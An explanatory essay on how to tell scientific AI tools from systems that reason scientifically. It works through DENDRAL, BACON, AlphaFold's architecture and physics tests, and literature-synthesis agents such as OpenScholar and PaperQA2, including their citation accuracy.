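# Telling scientific AI tools apart from AI that reasons scientifically

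## What counts as a tool, an agent and scientific reasoning?

Artificial intelligence (AI) software for science falls into two broad kinds. Some programs perform one fixed operation on request, such as summarising papers or flagging odd images. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Other systems carry out a series of connected research tasks, in which they propose a hypothesis, choose an experiment, read the result and pick what to do next. Researchers call the most ambitious of these "AI scientists", but the name describes an aim and is not evidence of ability. The terms needed to tell the two kinds apart are easiest to define using a single piece of research.

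### The research loop

Suppose a hospital laboratory finds a bacterial strain that keeps growing in a drug that kills related strains, and a microbiologist wants to know why. The investigation follows a cycle called the research loop, and each step requires a decision by a person or an AI system.

1. Choose the question. The laboratory could ask how the strain survives, where it came from or which other drug would kill it. The microbiologist picks survival.
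2. Form hypotheses. The cell might pump the drug out, destroy it with an enzyme, or carry an altered version of the molecule that the drug attacks. Someone decides what goes on this list and what to try first.
3. Design a test. A chemical that blocks pumps should restore the drug's effect if a pump is responsible, and should change little if an enzyme is. Someone picks the dose and the comparison strain, and says beforehand which result would count against the pump.
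4. Run the test, and decide whether the run was sound. A contaminated plate is a failed experiment and leaves the hypothesis where it was.
5. Interpret the result. Say growth falls by a third. That could mean a pump, or it could mean that the blocker is mildly poisonous to any bacterium.
6. Revise. The microbiologist drops the pump, keeps it alongside another mechanism or repeats the test, and then either goes round again or stops and publishes.

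### Tools, agents and autonomy

A tool performs a requested operation and leaves the decisions before and after it to people. A program that scans the strain's genome and lists genes resembling known pump genes is a tool, however clever the scan, because the microbiologist chose the question and still has to work out what the list means. An agent pursues a goal over several steps and chooses each action based on earlier results. Given the goal of explaining the resistance, an agent might scan the genome, find a pump gene, look up blockers, request the test and, when the blocker has no effect, investigate enzymes instead. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Eren and Perez, 2025) describes such agents as running a loop of sensing, planning, acting and reflecting that continues from the literature review to the analysis.

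Most recent agents consist of a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network trained to predict text, and a scaffold, the software that turns the LLM's text into action. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scaffold formats the prompts, passes the model's requests to the right tools, adds the results to the conversation and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. In the bacterium case, the LLM would write a request to search for pump genes, and the scaffold would run the search and paste the hits into the next prompt.

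Autonomy is how much of the work a system does without human decisions. The essay *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* sets aside the word's associations with moral philosophy and uses "autonomous" to mean only that a machine can act without external supervision or control. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, grades autonomy on a six-level scale and asks researchers to report it separately from capability, reliability and the importance of the findings, since a system at the top of the scale may still produce trivial or incorrect work.

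### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about whether a system "does science" tend to mix up three questions: what the system computes, which decisions it makes in the research process, and whether different results would have led it to a different conclusion.

The bacterium example shows how far the answers can diverge. A neural network trained on thousands of genomes might almost always predict correctly which drugs a strain will resist. Its computation is excellent, but it makes none of the six decisions, and its output stays the same whatever the pump-blocker test shows, unless someone retrains it. An agent might pick the pump hypothesis, order the test, receive a clean negative result and still write a report blaming the pump. It has made every decision after the choice of question, but it didn't use the test result to reach its conclusion. That conclusion could still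 be true, for example if the blocker had degraded in the freezer. Ríos-García and colleagues found that LLM agents often gather a result and carry on without using it. A third program might only adjust the odds on three hypotheses that the microbiologist typed in, each time a new plate count arrives. Its arithmetic is simple and it decides almost nothing, yet it is the only one of the three whose conclusion changes with the results.

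### DENDRAL and BACON

Programs whose conclusions visibly depended on data existed decades before today's neural predictors. DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in 1965, was designed to infer a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, the record an instrument makes when it breaks a molecule into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), the builders' retrospective, describes three stages. A planner derived constraints on the structure from the spectrum. A generator then listed, exactly once each, all the arrangements of the atoms that the constraints and the rules of chemical bonding allowed. Finally, PREDICTOR calculated the spectrum each candidate should produce, for comparison with the laboratory spectrum, and rejected candidates that failed. The programs excluded structures only for stated reasons, and their builders expected them to keep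 a record of the reasoning steps.

DENDRAL formed hypotheses and tested them, but it did not choose the molecule or run the spectrometer, and chemists supplied many of the constraints by hand. In one session that Lindsay and colleagues print, ten facts and assumptions about a compound of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen left 47 possible structures, and the chemist had to narrow the list further. The program could reject a candidate structure, and the team also tried to have it repair one by adjusting the structure to shrink the gap between predicted and observed spectra. The repairs did not work because a very small change in a molecule can change its spectrum enormously. King calls DENDRAL the world's first expert system (a program that applies codified specialist knowledge). Its builders thought the title debatable, and concluded that helping problem solvers was a more realistic goal than replacing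 them.

BACON, a family of programs developed from 1978, searched for laws in tables of numbers. Its core rule is simple enough to follow by hand. If two quantities rise together, the program computes their ratio; if one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. It stops when a result stays constant. Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* reprints the distances (D) and orbital periods (P) from which the first version recovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion. Applying the rule produces the last three columns.

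| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

BACON looks for a constant relationship between a planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P). D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two terms and gets D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that a later version, which worked from realistic planetary figures, also recovered a form of the ideal gas law.

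Heeffer objects that people had done much of the discovering beforehand. BACON's builders admitted that they had contrived the planetary figures above to fit the law exactly. For the law of refraction, which relates the angles at which light enters and leaves a surface, they told one version to look at the sines of the angles, which is most of the answer. Heeffer then considers the data that astronomers actually had, Ptolemy's second-century refraction tables. A quadratic fits those tables perfectly but is the wrong law. For light passing from air to water, it is r = 0.825i − 0.0025i², where i is the angle of incidence and r is the angle of refraction, and it reproduces all eight of Ptolemy's values. Ptolemy seems to have smoothed his measurements with an arithmetical rule, so a version of BACON that could fit polynomials would probably have recovered that rule and reported it as a physical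 law.

Inspection has limits, because anyone can check each step of BACON's reasoning and still miss that the table was partly made up. With LLM agents, by contrast, Ríos-García and colleagues argue that even the process that leads to a conclusion is largely closed to scrutiny, because the agents' behaviour comes from statistical regularities learned in training rather than written rules.

### Three senses of scientific reasoning

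In a weak sense of scientific reasoning, any inference from data counts. This sense is useless for sorting systems because it includes BACON, the resistance predictor and even a spreadsheet that fits a line through some points.

From here on, "scientific reasoning" has a stricter meaning, which is forming hypotheses, testing them against evidence and revising them when the evidence disagrees. This kind of reasoning can be checked for in a log. In the bacterium case, the log should show the blocker failing and confidence in the pump hypothesis falling as a result. Ríos-García and colleagues look for this by labelling the steps of an agent's record as hypothesis, test, update and so on, and mapping how the steps depend on one another. DENDRAL meets most of this definition, since it dropped candidates that failed the test, but it falls short on revision.

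In a strong sense, scientific reasoning also requires the reasoner to understand what it has found. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) takes its account of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. On that account, people can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, a microbiologist who understands pumps can see without calculating that the strain may well survive other drugs that the same pump can carry.

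Krenn and colleagues use this account to separate three roles for a machine. A computational microscope supplies information that experiments cannot yet reach. Simulations of the coronavirus spike protein revealed new functions for the sugars attached to it, and scientists drew a general idea from them. A source of inspiration produces something surprising that people then explain. A search through possible quantum-optics experiments returned one with far more entanglement (a form of correlation between particles) than expected, and the physicists worked out why and reused the principle. In both roles, people do the understanding. An agent of understanding would itself generalise an insight and apply it to new phenomena. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues found no example of one in the literature or among the dozens of scientists they surveyed.

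They offer two conditions, each meant to be sufficient for a machine to have understanding. The first is that it can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context. The second is that it can transfer its understanding to a human expert. The second condition leads to a test modelled on Turing's. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions teacher and student separately, and the teacher passes if the referee cannot find a difference in quality between their explanations.

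Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, concede that the condition "without exact calculations" is hard to apply to an algorithm and that the teaching test does not scale. In their own field, an AI search found more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, outperform human designs, and physicists analysed them for half a year without learning why they work. The software's failure to teach the physicists does not settle whether it understood the designs, because the conditions are sufficient for understanding but not necessary.

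Philosophers disagree about present systems too. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, treats understanding as a matter of skills, which are learnable, task-specific and partly under the holder's control, and denies that any current or near-future algorithm has it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find three tiers of organisation inside the networks that could support something like understanding. The highest is a compact circuit that replaces many memorised facts. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a network could have such a circuit without the control over its use that Stuart requires. The abstract of a paper De Regt co-authored, reproduced in Radboud University's *New publication on Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Understanding*, acknowledges that there is currently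 no good way to measure scientific understanding in humans or machines. Until there is one, we can't classify many systems by the strong sense and have to rely on the working sense.

### King's four classes

King sorts whole systems into classes. An assistant supports one or more scientific activities under close human direction. An agentic system plans and carries out multi-step computational research but need not act in the physical world. A self-driving laboratory selects, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain, and an AI scientist combines hypotheses, experiments, interpretation and revision in one loop. The classes might apply to the resistant strain as follows.

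| Class | What it might do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | List the strain's likely pump genes | Every step of the loop |
| Agentic system | Read papers, analyse stored genomes, report a likely mechanism | The question, and whether to test the report in a laboratory |
| Self-driving laboratory | Vary doses of drug and blocker over hundreds of plates to find the mixture that best stops growth | The question, the ingredients and the measure of success |
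| AI scientist | Propose pump, enzyme and altered target, run the test that best separates them, revise | The broad goal and the limits |

The self-driving laboratory in the table could find an excellent mixture without investigating why the strain resists. King makes the general point that such a laboratory may optimise an objective without forming any explicit hypothesis.

King grants that the classes overlap, but they also rest on different questions. When he discusses systems now in use, he replaces "assistant" with "predictive scientific AI" and puts AlphaFold there. The first term describes who directs the work and the second describes what the software computes, so one program can easily be both. King is also not neutral, since he places Adam, a robot from his own yeast research, at the head of the AI scientist class. His standard for that class is still strict. Any break in the loop,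 he writes, returns a system to the status of a tool. Of his four definitions, only the one for AI scientists mentions revising hypotheses, so an agent that runs every experiment itself but ignores the results does not qualify as an AI scientist.

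## What does AlphaFold do, and is any of it reasoning?

AlphaFold's builders use words such as "hypothesis" and "reasoning" to describe how it works internally, and the program improves its answer over many internal steps. Whether those words fit depends on what happens in these steps, which is easiest to see by following one protein through them.

LmrP is a protein of 408 amino acids, or residues, from the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis*. It pumps drugs out of the cell, which the microbiologist in the earlier example suspects the resistant strain is doing. LmrP was also a target in CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind test in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median backbone error in that test was 0.96 ångströms, less than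 the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

### From a sequence to a structure

Before the neural network runs, standard programs search databases of protein sequences, one of which holds more than two billion, for relatives of LmrP. They arrange the relatives in rows so that corresponding positions share a column, which produces a table called a multiple sequence alignment. The table contains clues to the protein's shape. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) explain in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* that a mutation in one residue can put pressure on a residue that touches it to mutate as well, so positions that change together across the family are probably close together in the fold. The search may also find known structures of related proteins, called templates.

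The network converts this material into two tables of numbers. One has the same layout as the alignment. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues, or about 166,000 entries for LmrP. Each entry is a list of numbers describing how the two residues relate, and a simple calculation on that list gives an estimated distance between them.

The next stage is the Evoformer, a stack of 48 processing blocks. Each block uses the current pair entries to guide how it processes the alignment, then uses the alignment to update the pair entries. For residues *i* and *j*, it multiplies the numbers in column *i* by those in column *j* for each sequence, adds up the products over all the sequences and uses the total to update the pair entry. The block also pushes the pair entries towards agreement with one another. In any structure, the distance from *i* to *k* cannot exceed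 the distance from *i* to *j* plus the distance from *j* to *k*, so if *j* is 5 ångströms from both *i* and *k*, then *i* and *k* cannot be 12 ångströms apart. The designers arranged the updates in triangles, so that the entries for two sides feed into the entry for the third, but they didn't code in this distance rule. The network had to learn how to use the entries.

The structure module then builds the protein's 3D structure. It treats the 408 residues as separate rigid pieces, starts them all at the same point, and shifts and rotates them over several rounds. The links between neighbours can break during these rounds, so one part of the chain can move without moving the rest. At the end, a conventional physics program repairs the bonds, which removes impossible geometry but does not make the structure more accurate.

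Finally, the network takes its own output as input and repeats the whole process, which the team calls recycling. For LmrP, the network had both of the protein's domains (its compact halves) right within the first few layers, and took longer to adjust how they pack together. ORF8, a coronavirus protein, was much harder. Its predicted structure changed several times, and the network needed nearly its full depth. The network takes about a minute on one graphics processor for a protein of LmrP's size.

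### Confidence scores

AlphaFold gives every residue a score called pLDDT. It predicts another score, lDDT, which researchers can calculate only once they know the true structure. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* defines lDDT in terms of the distances between pairs of atoms that lie close together in the true structure. The score is the average of the shares of these distances that the prediction preserves to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If there were only four such distances and the prediction missed them by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 ångströms, the shares would be 25, 50, 75 and 75 per cent, and the score would be about 56.

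During training, a small part of AlphaFold's network learned to estimate, from the network's internal values, how accurate the predicted structure is at each position. This estimate is called pLDDT. A score above 90 means very high confidence, 70 to 90 suggests the backbone is right, and below 50 means the predicted position is nearly useless. On 10,795 protein chains released after the training data ended, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the estimated and actual scores.

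A second score, the predicted aligned error (PAE), covers pairs of residues. *AlphaFold2 Reveals Structural Patterns of Seasonal Haplotype Diversification* describes it as confidence in their relative positions. A prediction of a pump could have a high pLDDT throughout both halves and a large PAE between them. A biologist could then trust the shape of each half but not the angle between the halves, which matters because the drug passes between them.

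Both scores are useful predictions of error, but they come from the same network as the structure, so a high score is not separate evidence that the structure is right.

### AlphaFold 3 and its successors

AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of proteins. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to proteins in complexes with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 processes the alignment in only four small blocks and replaces the Evoformer with a simpler "pairformer", which works mainly on the pair representation.

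The team also replaced the structure module with a diffusion module. In training, they added random noise to the atom positions of known structures, and the module learned to recover the originals. At run time, the module starts from random positions and removes the noise in stages. Different random starts can give different structures, and the user takes the one with the best ranking score. For antibodies bound to their targets, the top-ranked structure was still improving at 1,000 starts.

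This kind of generator can produce neat structure where the real protein is floppy. To reduce this problem, Abramson and colleagues added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to the training data, because those show floppy regions as long, loose loops. AlphaFold 3 also gave part of a molecule the wrong handedness in 4.4 per cent of cases on one benchmark. It predicts single, static shapes, which can be wrong for proteins that move. The protein cereblon, for example, is open when empty and closes around a bound molecule, but the model produced the closed form in both cases.

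The nearest thing to an AlphaFold 4 in late 2026 is IsoDDE, a drug-design system from Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet spun out of DeepMind. According to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026), the company's technical report gives IsoDDE a 50 per cent success rate on protein–drug pairs wholly unlike its training data, more than 26 points above AlphaFold 3. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated the company's figures. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, describes IsoDDE as fully proprietary and says open alternatives such as Boltz-2, Chai-1 and OpenFold3 roughly match AlphaFold 3 on standard tests.

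In a November 2026 funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) called the models inside IsoDDE "simulation" models and used "reason" only for separate agents that work alongside them. This distinction is more careful than the one in the AlphaFold papers, although calling the models "simulation" models is also a claim about physics.

### What people decide

Someone other than AlphaFold has to choose LmrP. King makes the general point that people usually give predictive models the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success.

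AlphaFold 2's developers trained it on experimental structures released up to April 2018. They then used a trained version to predict about 356,000 more structures, and these predictions made up three-quarters of the examples used to train the final network. They also devised the main measure of success, a formula that penalises misplaced atoms as seen from each residue in turn. When AlphaFold 3 kept producing molecules of the wrong handedness, its developers added a penalty for that to the score used to rank its predictions. The developers chose the general direction too. In his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper (2024) recalls that after the first AlphaFold the team set out to build physics into the network and to predict structures without evolutionary information.

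The software does make one selection by itself. Five separately trained versions of AlphaFold 2 each predict the protein's structure, and the program keeps the prediction with the highest confidence.

After the run, the microbiologist has a shape and a set of scores. A pump-like shape does not show that this strain pumps out this drug, because the cell may make too little of the protein or the drug may not fit it. She still has to decide whether the structure supports the pump explanation over the enzyme one, and what to test next. In drug searches that use AlphaFold 2 models, too, AlphaFold supplies the structure, and separate docking software fits candidate molecules into it and scores them. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* recounts that such searches turned up new binding molecules about as good and as numerous as those found using experimental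 structures.

### The word "reasoning" in the 2021 paper

Jumper and colleagues write that the Evoformer's exchange of information allows "direct reasoning about the spatial and evolutionary relationships". They say that "a concrete structural hypothesis" arises early and that the network keeps refining it, and they call each intermediate structure "the belief of the network". A later review, *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, also uses this language, saying that AlphaFold 3's equivalent module "essentially reasons in sequence space".

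The evidence for the phrase about a hypothesis comes from an experiment on the network. The team froze the trained network and trained 48 extra structure modules, one to read out a structure after each Evoformer block. Four passes through the blocks gave 192 intermediate structures for each protein. For most proteins, the structures improved smoothly after the first few blocks until they could improve no further.

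So the network holds information about a definite shape early on, and later blocks change it. An ordinary run builds a structure only at the end of each pass and doesn't choose among 192 candidates. Researchers added components to extract the other structures. The paper uses "reasoning" to mean combining clues about which residues are close into one consistent arrangement. That is scientific reasoning in the weak sense, which BACON and the spreadsheet also meet, but not in the working sense, which requires a test that the hypothesis could fail.

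### Has the network learned physics?

If AlphaFold contained a working model of the forces in a protein, the refinement might be a kind of internal test in which it produces a shape, checks it against those forces, and adjusts it.

Roney and Ovchinnikov propose that AlphaFold 2 has learned an "energy function", a score that is best near the protein's real shape, though they note that it is not a literal physical energy. They think the alignment gets the network to roughly the right region among an astronomical number of possible shapes, and the later layers then find the nearest shape with a good score.

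They tested the idea by taking the alignment away. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and, as a template, a decoy, which is a candidate structure of known quality. They blanked out the decoy's own sequence because a close match had made AlphaFold overconfident. They scored each decoy by multiplying AlphaFold's confidence in the local structure (pLDDT), its confidence in the overall shape, and the similarity between the decoy and the structure AlphaFold returned. Over 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with the decoys' true quality. The hand-built energy function of Rosetta, a standard modelling package, reached 0.760, and a neural network designed for the task reached 0.831. With neither alignment nor template, AlphaFold's own structures were poor, averaging 0.408 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so it could rank structures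 that it could not find itself. The method also beat every entrant in CASP14's contest for judging structures, which used a fresh set of proteins.

This is good evidence that AlphaFold has a general ability to score structures without depending on the alignment. It is weaker evidence that AlphaFold has learned physics, since a network could rank decoys well by learning what natural proteins usually look like.

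Separating the two explanations requires changing the physics and checking whether the prediction changes. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports such tests on AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. All four are co-folding models, which predict the joint structure of a protein and the molecule it binds. One test used CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier, partly through positively charged residues that hold ATP's negative phosphates. The researchers replaced the eleven residues that touch ATP. In other tests they altered only the molecule. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often the molecule would stay bound.

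| Change | Chance of staying bound, by simulation | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None (CDK2 with ATP) | 0.61 | All four put ATP in its pocket |
| All eleven residues become glycine, the smallest amino acid | 0.42 | All four leave ATP there |
| All eleven become bulky phenylalanine | 0.00 | Two leave ATP fully inside; the others shift it but stay near the pocket |
| Each becomes an unlike amino acid | 0.00 | ATP stays in the old site, in several cases with atoms overlapping |
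| Positive groups replace ATP's phosphates | 0.00 | At the highest charge, two models move it partly out and two barely move it |

The glycine result proves little, because in the researchers' own simulation ATP would still be bound 42 per cent of the time, held by its contacts with the protein's backbone. The phenylalanine and unlike-residue results are much stronger evidence, because in those cases the simulated chance of binding is zero and the old pocket is full. Masters and colleagues found the pattern more broadly when they made the same three kinds of change to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on each. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78 per cent had the molecule in the right place before the changes, and between 42 and 52 per cent still had it in that place afterwards.

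Masters and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A search with the altered sequence probably returns the same relatives and templates as before, leaving much of the network's input unchanged. *Rosetta Energy Analysis of AlphaFold2 models* found that AlphaFold 2 responds more robustly to a mutation made throughout the alignment than to one made in the input sequence alone, which fits this explanation. But the explanation doesn't cover the charged versions of ATP, because in those tests the alignment was correct and the model received the altered molecule directly.

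One of their tests is also harder to interpret than they suggest. They added methyl groups one at a time to glucose, which should weaken its binding to an enzyme, and praised Chai-1 for predicting that the sugar would detach after the first. In their simulation, the sugar was still bound 81 per cent of the time with one methyl group and 6 per cent with two, so Chai-1's prediction changed too early. All their tests compare predictions with physical arguments and simulations, because nobody made the altered proteins and measured them.

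The two studies can both be right. Roney and Ovchinnikov used AlphaFold 2 to rank shapes for natural proteins. Masters and colleagues tested how later models placed small molecules in pockets that evolution would never produce. A model of the underlying forces should manage both tasks, but a score learned from natural structures could do very well at the first and fail at the second, which is roughly what happened. Most likely, these networks have learned patterns that physics produces, along with some response to charge and crowding, but familiar patterns often override that response. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests on IsoDDE because it is closed.

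### Refinement and revision

AlphaFold's inputs are complete before the first block starts, and everything after that is calculation. Even if it had learned physics perfectly, it would therefore not be testing a hypothesis in the working sense. Its passes are similar to finding the square root of 2 by repeated correction, which gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Each value replaces a worse one and a rule measures the remaining error, but no observation of the world could count against any of them.

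Working from fixed data does not by itself show whether a program is reasoning. DENDRAL also worked from a spectrum recorded beforehand, but it checked each candidate structure against that spectrum. AlphaFold has no such step for LmrP. The alignment is evidence about LmrP's relatives and constrains the answer, but the network returns a structure however badly the evidence fits together, and the closest it comes to rejecting one is giving it a low confidence score (pLDDT).

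Suppose a laboratory then solved the pump's structure and found the two halves at a different angle. Running AlphaFold again on the same inputs would give much the same prediction. To change it, someone would have to retrain the network or supply the new structure as a template. Some successors make this easier. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that Boltz-2 accepts distance constraints and that Chai-1 accepts mass-spectrometry data. With these tools, a measurement can change the next prediction, but whoever chose the measurement, entered it and judged the new structure against the old is the one revising a hypothesis in light of evidence. If an agent calls the predictor and does those things, the agent is the system whose reasoning needs examining.

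## When does summarising the literature become forming a hypothesis?

AlphaFold has all its evidence before it starts, whereas a literature-synthesis model takes a question, retrieves papers and writes an answer that cites them. If the microbiologist asks how bacteria survive the drug, the model might report what other laboratories found about pumps, judge between two papers that disagree, or suggest a mechanism that no paper mentions. The first is summary and the last is a hypothesis, but the model can put both in one fluent paragraph.

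### From a question to a cited answer

OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its builders released all its parts. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) describe a seven-step process in *OpenScholar*.

1. Split the papers. The builders cut 45 million open-access papers into blocks of 250 words and attached the paper's title to each block, which gave 234 million passages.
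2. Turn passages into vectors. A small neural network converts each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. This happens once, in advance.
3. Retrieve. The network converts the question into a vector too, and the software fetches the 100 passages whose vectors lie nearest. It adds papers from a keyword search and a web search.
4. Rerank. A second network reads the question together with each passage and scores how relevant the passage is. This takes longer than comparing vectors but catches passages that share a subject with the question and don't help to answer it. For questions that need several papers, the top ten passages go forward.
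5. Draft. An LLM writes an answer from those passages, with citations.
6. Search again. The LLM writes up to three comments on its own draft. If a comment identifies missing material, the LLM also writes a new query, and the software retrieves more passages before the LLM revises the answer.
7. Check the citations. The LLM goes through the claims that need support and adds a citation from the retrieved passages where one is missing.

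To see which steps matter, Asai and colleagues removed them one at a time and scored the citations out of 100. The score falls when a claim lacks a supporting citation or when a citation does not support its claim. For OpenScholar-8B, which uses a small LLM trained for the job, removing the reranker cut the score from 47.9 to 28.2, while removing self-criticism raised it slightly, to 50.2. When GPT-4o, a much larger model, did the writing, removing self-criticism cut the score from 39.5 to 31.0. Self-criticism seems to help only if the model is good enough to act on its own comments.

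PaperQA2 performs similar operations in a flexible order. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024), an LLM chooses between searching for papers, gathering evidence, following citations from useful papers and writing an answer. To gather evidence, the system takes the 30 passages nearest to the question, and an LLM summarises each one as it relates to the question and scores its relevance. Only the most relevant summaries go into the final prompt. When the team forced the system to follow a fixed sequence, its accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to lower recall, because the agent could no longer change its keywords after a search found few relevant papers.

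PaperQA2 is therefore an agent that determines how to search for an answer, but the microbiologist can use it as a tool because she decides what to ask and what to do with the reply.

### Comparisons with experts

Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings. Each answer appeared in the body of a paper but not in the abstract. Nine people who held or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science answered subsets of the same questions. They had about a week and full internet access, and were paid $3 to $12 per question to encourage correct answers.

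PaperQA2 answered 66 per cent of all the questions correctly and the humans 68 per cent, which is not a significant difference. PaperQA2 declined to answer 22 per cent of the questions. Among the questions each side chose to answer, it was right 85 per cent of the time and the humans 74 per cent. On this test, "superhuman" means that PaperQA2 gave fewer wrong answers than the humans without finding more correct ones.

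The team also had PaperQA2 write encyclopaedia articles on 240 human genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. Experts checked 375 statements without knowing which source each came from. The citation failed to support the claim in 13.5 per cent of PaperQA2's statements and 24.9 per cent of Wikipedia's. A specialist's review article would be a harder comparison than Wikipedia.

OpenScholar's main comparison with humans used 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine. Researchers spent just under an hour writing each answer, and 16 experts then compared their answers with the machine-written ones.

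| System | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tie | Expert's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 32% | 14% | 54% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% |

Both versions of OpenScholar produced answers at least twice as long as the human ones, so Asai and colleagues shortened the GPT-4o version's answers for 50 of the questions. Evaluators still preferred these to the human answers or called a tie 75 per cent of the time, close to the 77 per cent for the full-length answers, so length does not explain the result.

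These preferences are weak evidence of accuracy. In a separate count, GPT-4o without retrieval invented 79 per cent of the papers it cited in computer science and 95 per cent in biomedicine, yet evaluators preferred its answers to an expert's almost a third of the time. They spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little to check many references. OpenScholar-8B invented no papers in the same count, but it still cited real papers that did not support its claims. Its citation score was about 48 out of 100, although the score is strict and ignores support from a citation in the next sentence.

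Newer commercial systems have the same weakness. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which between 78 per cent (OpenAI's Deep Research) and 94 per cent (Claude with search) of citations supported their claims. On another benchmark, of real user requests, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites a third, with a range of 40 to 80 per cent. The benchmarks differ too much to rank the systems, but the results on all three mean that a reader would still need to check the cited papers.

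Systems also miss papers. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents found 21 per cent of the papers that experts had cited on a topic, and three newer agents reached at most 25 per cent. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a biology benchmark whose team includes several of PaperQA2's builders, replaced the earlier version's multiple-choice questions with open ones and made systems find more of the material themselves. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points. Web search helped greatly with facts in a paper's main text, but systems still struggled to find the right paper and then read the right figure in it.

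### Swanson's link

Don Swanson's best-known work drew a new hypothesis from published papers. It concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up too readily in the cold. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that people with Raynaud's tend to have unusually viscous blood. In 1986 Swanson combined these findings and inferred that fish oil might help people with the syndrome. King notes that no publication directly connected the two, and credits Swanson with showing that new hypotheses can be implicit in papers that nobody has read together.

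The inference has a simple form:

- A affects B: fish oil lowers blood viscosity.
- B affects C: high viscosity contributes to Raynaud's.
- No paper joins A and C.
- So A may affect C.

Swanson's conclusion does not follow with certainty. Viscosity might be a result of the syndrome and not a cause, or fish oil might change it too little to matter. The conclusion is an inference and not a summary because it could be false even if a summary of the two sets of papers were completely accurate. Someone could check the summary by reading the papers, but would have to treat patients to check the conclusion.

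Choosing which candidates to pursue is also difficult. If Raynaud's had 50 known contributing factors and each factor had 100 substances that affect it, the same pattern would produce up to 5,000 candidate treatments. Most would be useless, and the pattern alone gives no reason to pick fish oil. *SMARTEN*, a paper on medical literature analysis, lists literature-based discovery as a separate field from literature search. One example it gives is a program that stores concepts related to Alzheimer's disease as a network and predicts missing links.

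A pipeline like OpenScholar's hinders this kind of inference in two ways. First, it retrieves passages that resemble the question, and the fish-oil papers do not mention Raynaud's, so something has to prompt a separate search on viscosity. Second, its citation check requires a passage that supports each claim. Passages support both premises of "Fish oil may relieve Raynaud's", but none supports the conclusion itself. A strict check would reject the one new idea in the answer, while a lax one might cite a paper about viscosity for it, making it look like an established finding.

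### Four kinds of output

Four things that a literature system can write need different checks. The statements in the table are invented examples.

| Output | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Restating a finding | "Fish oil lowered blood viscosity in this trial." | Read the cited paper |
| Weighing conflicting findings | "Two small trials found an effect, but the larger and better-run trial did not." | Compare the quality and results of all the relevant studies |
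| Inferring an unstated link | "Fish oil may relieve Raynaud's." | Search for earlier statements of the link, then run an experiment |
| Proposing a test of the link | "Give patients fish oil or a placebo for a winter and count their attacks." | Ask which result would count against the link |

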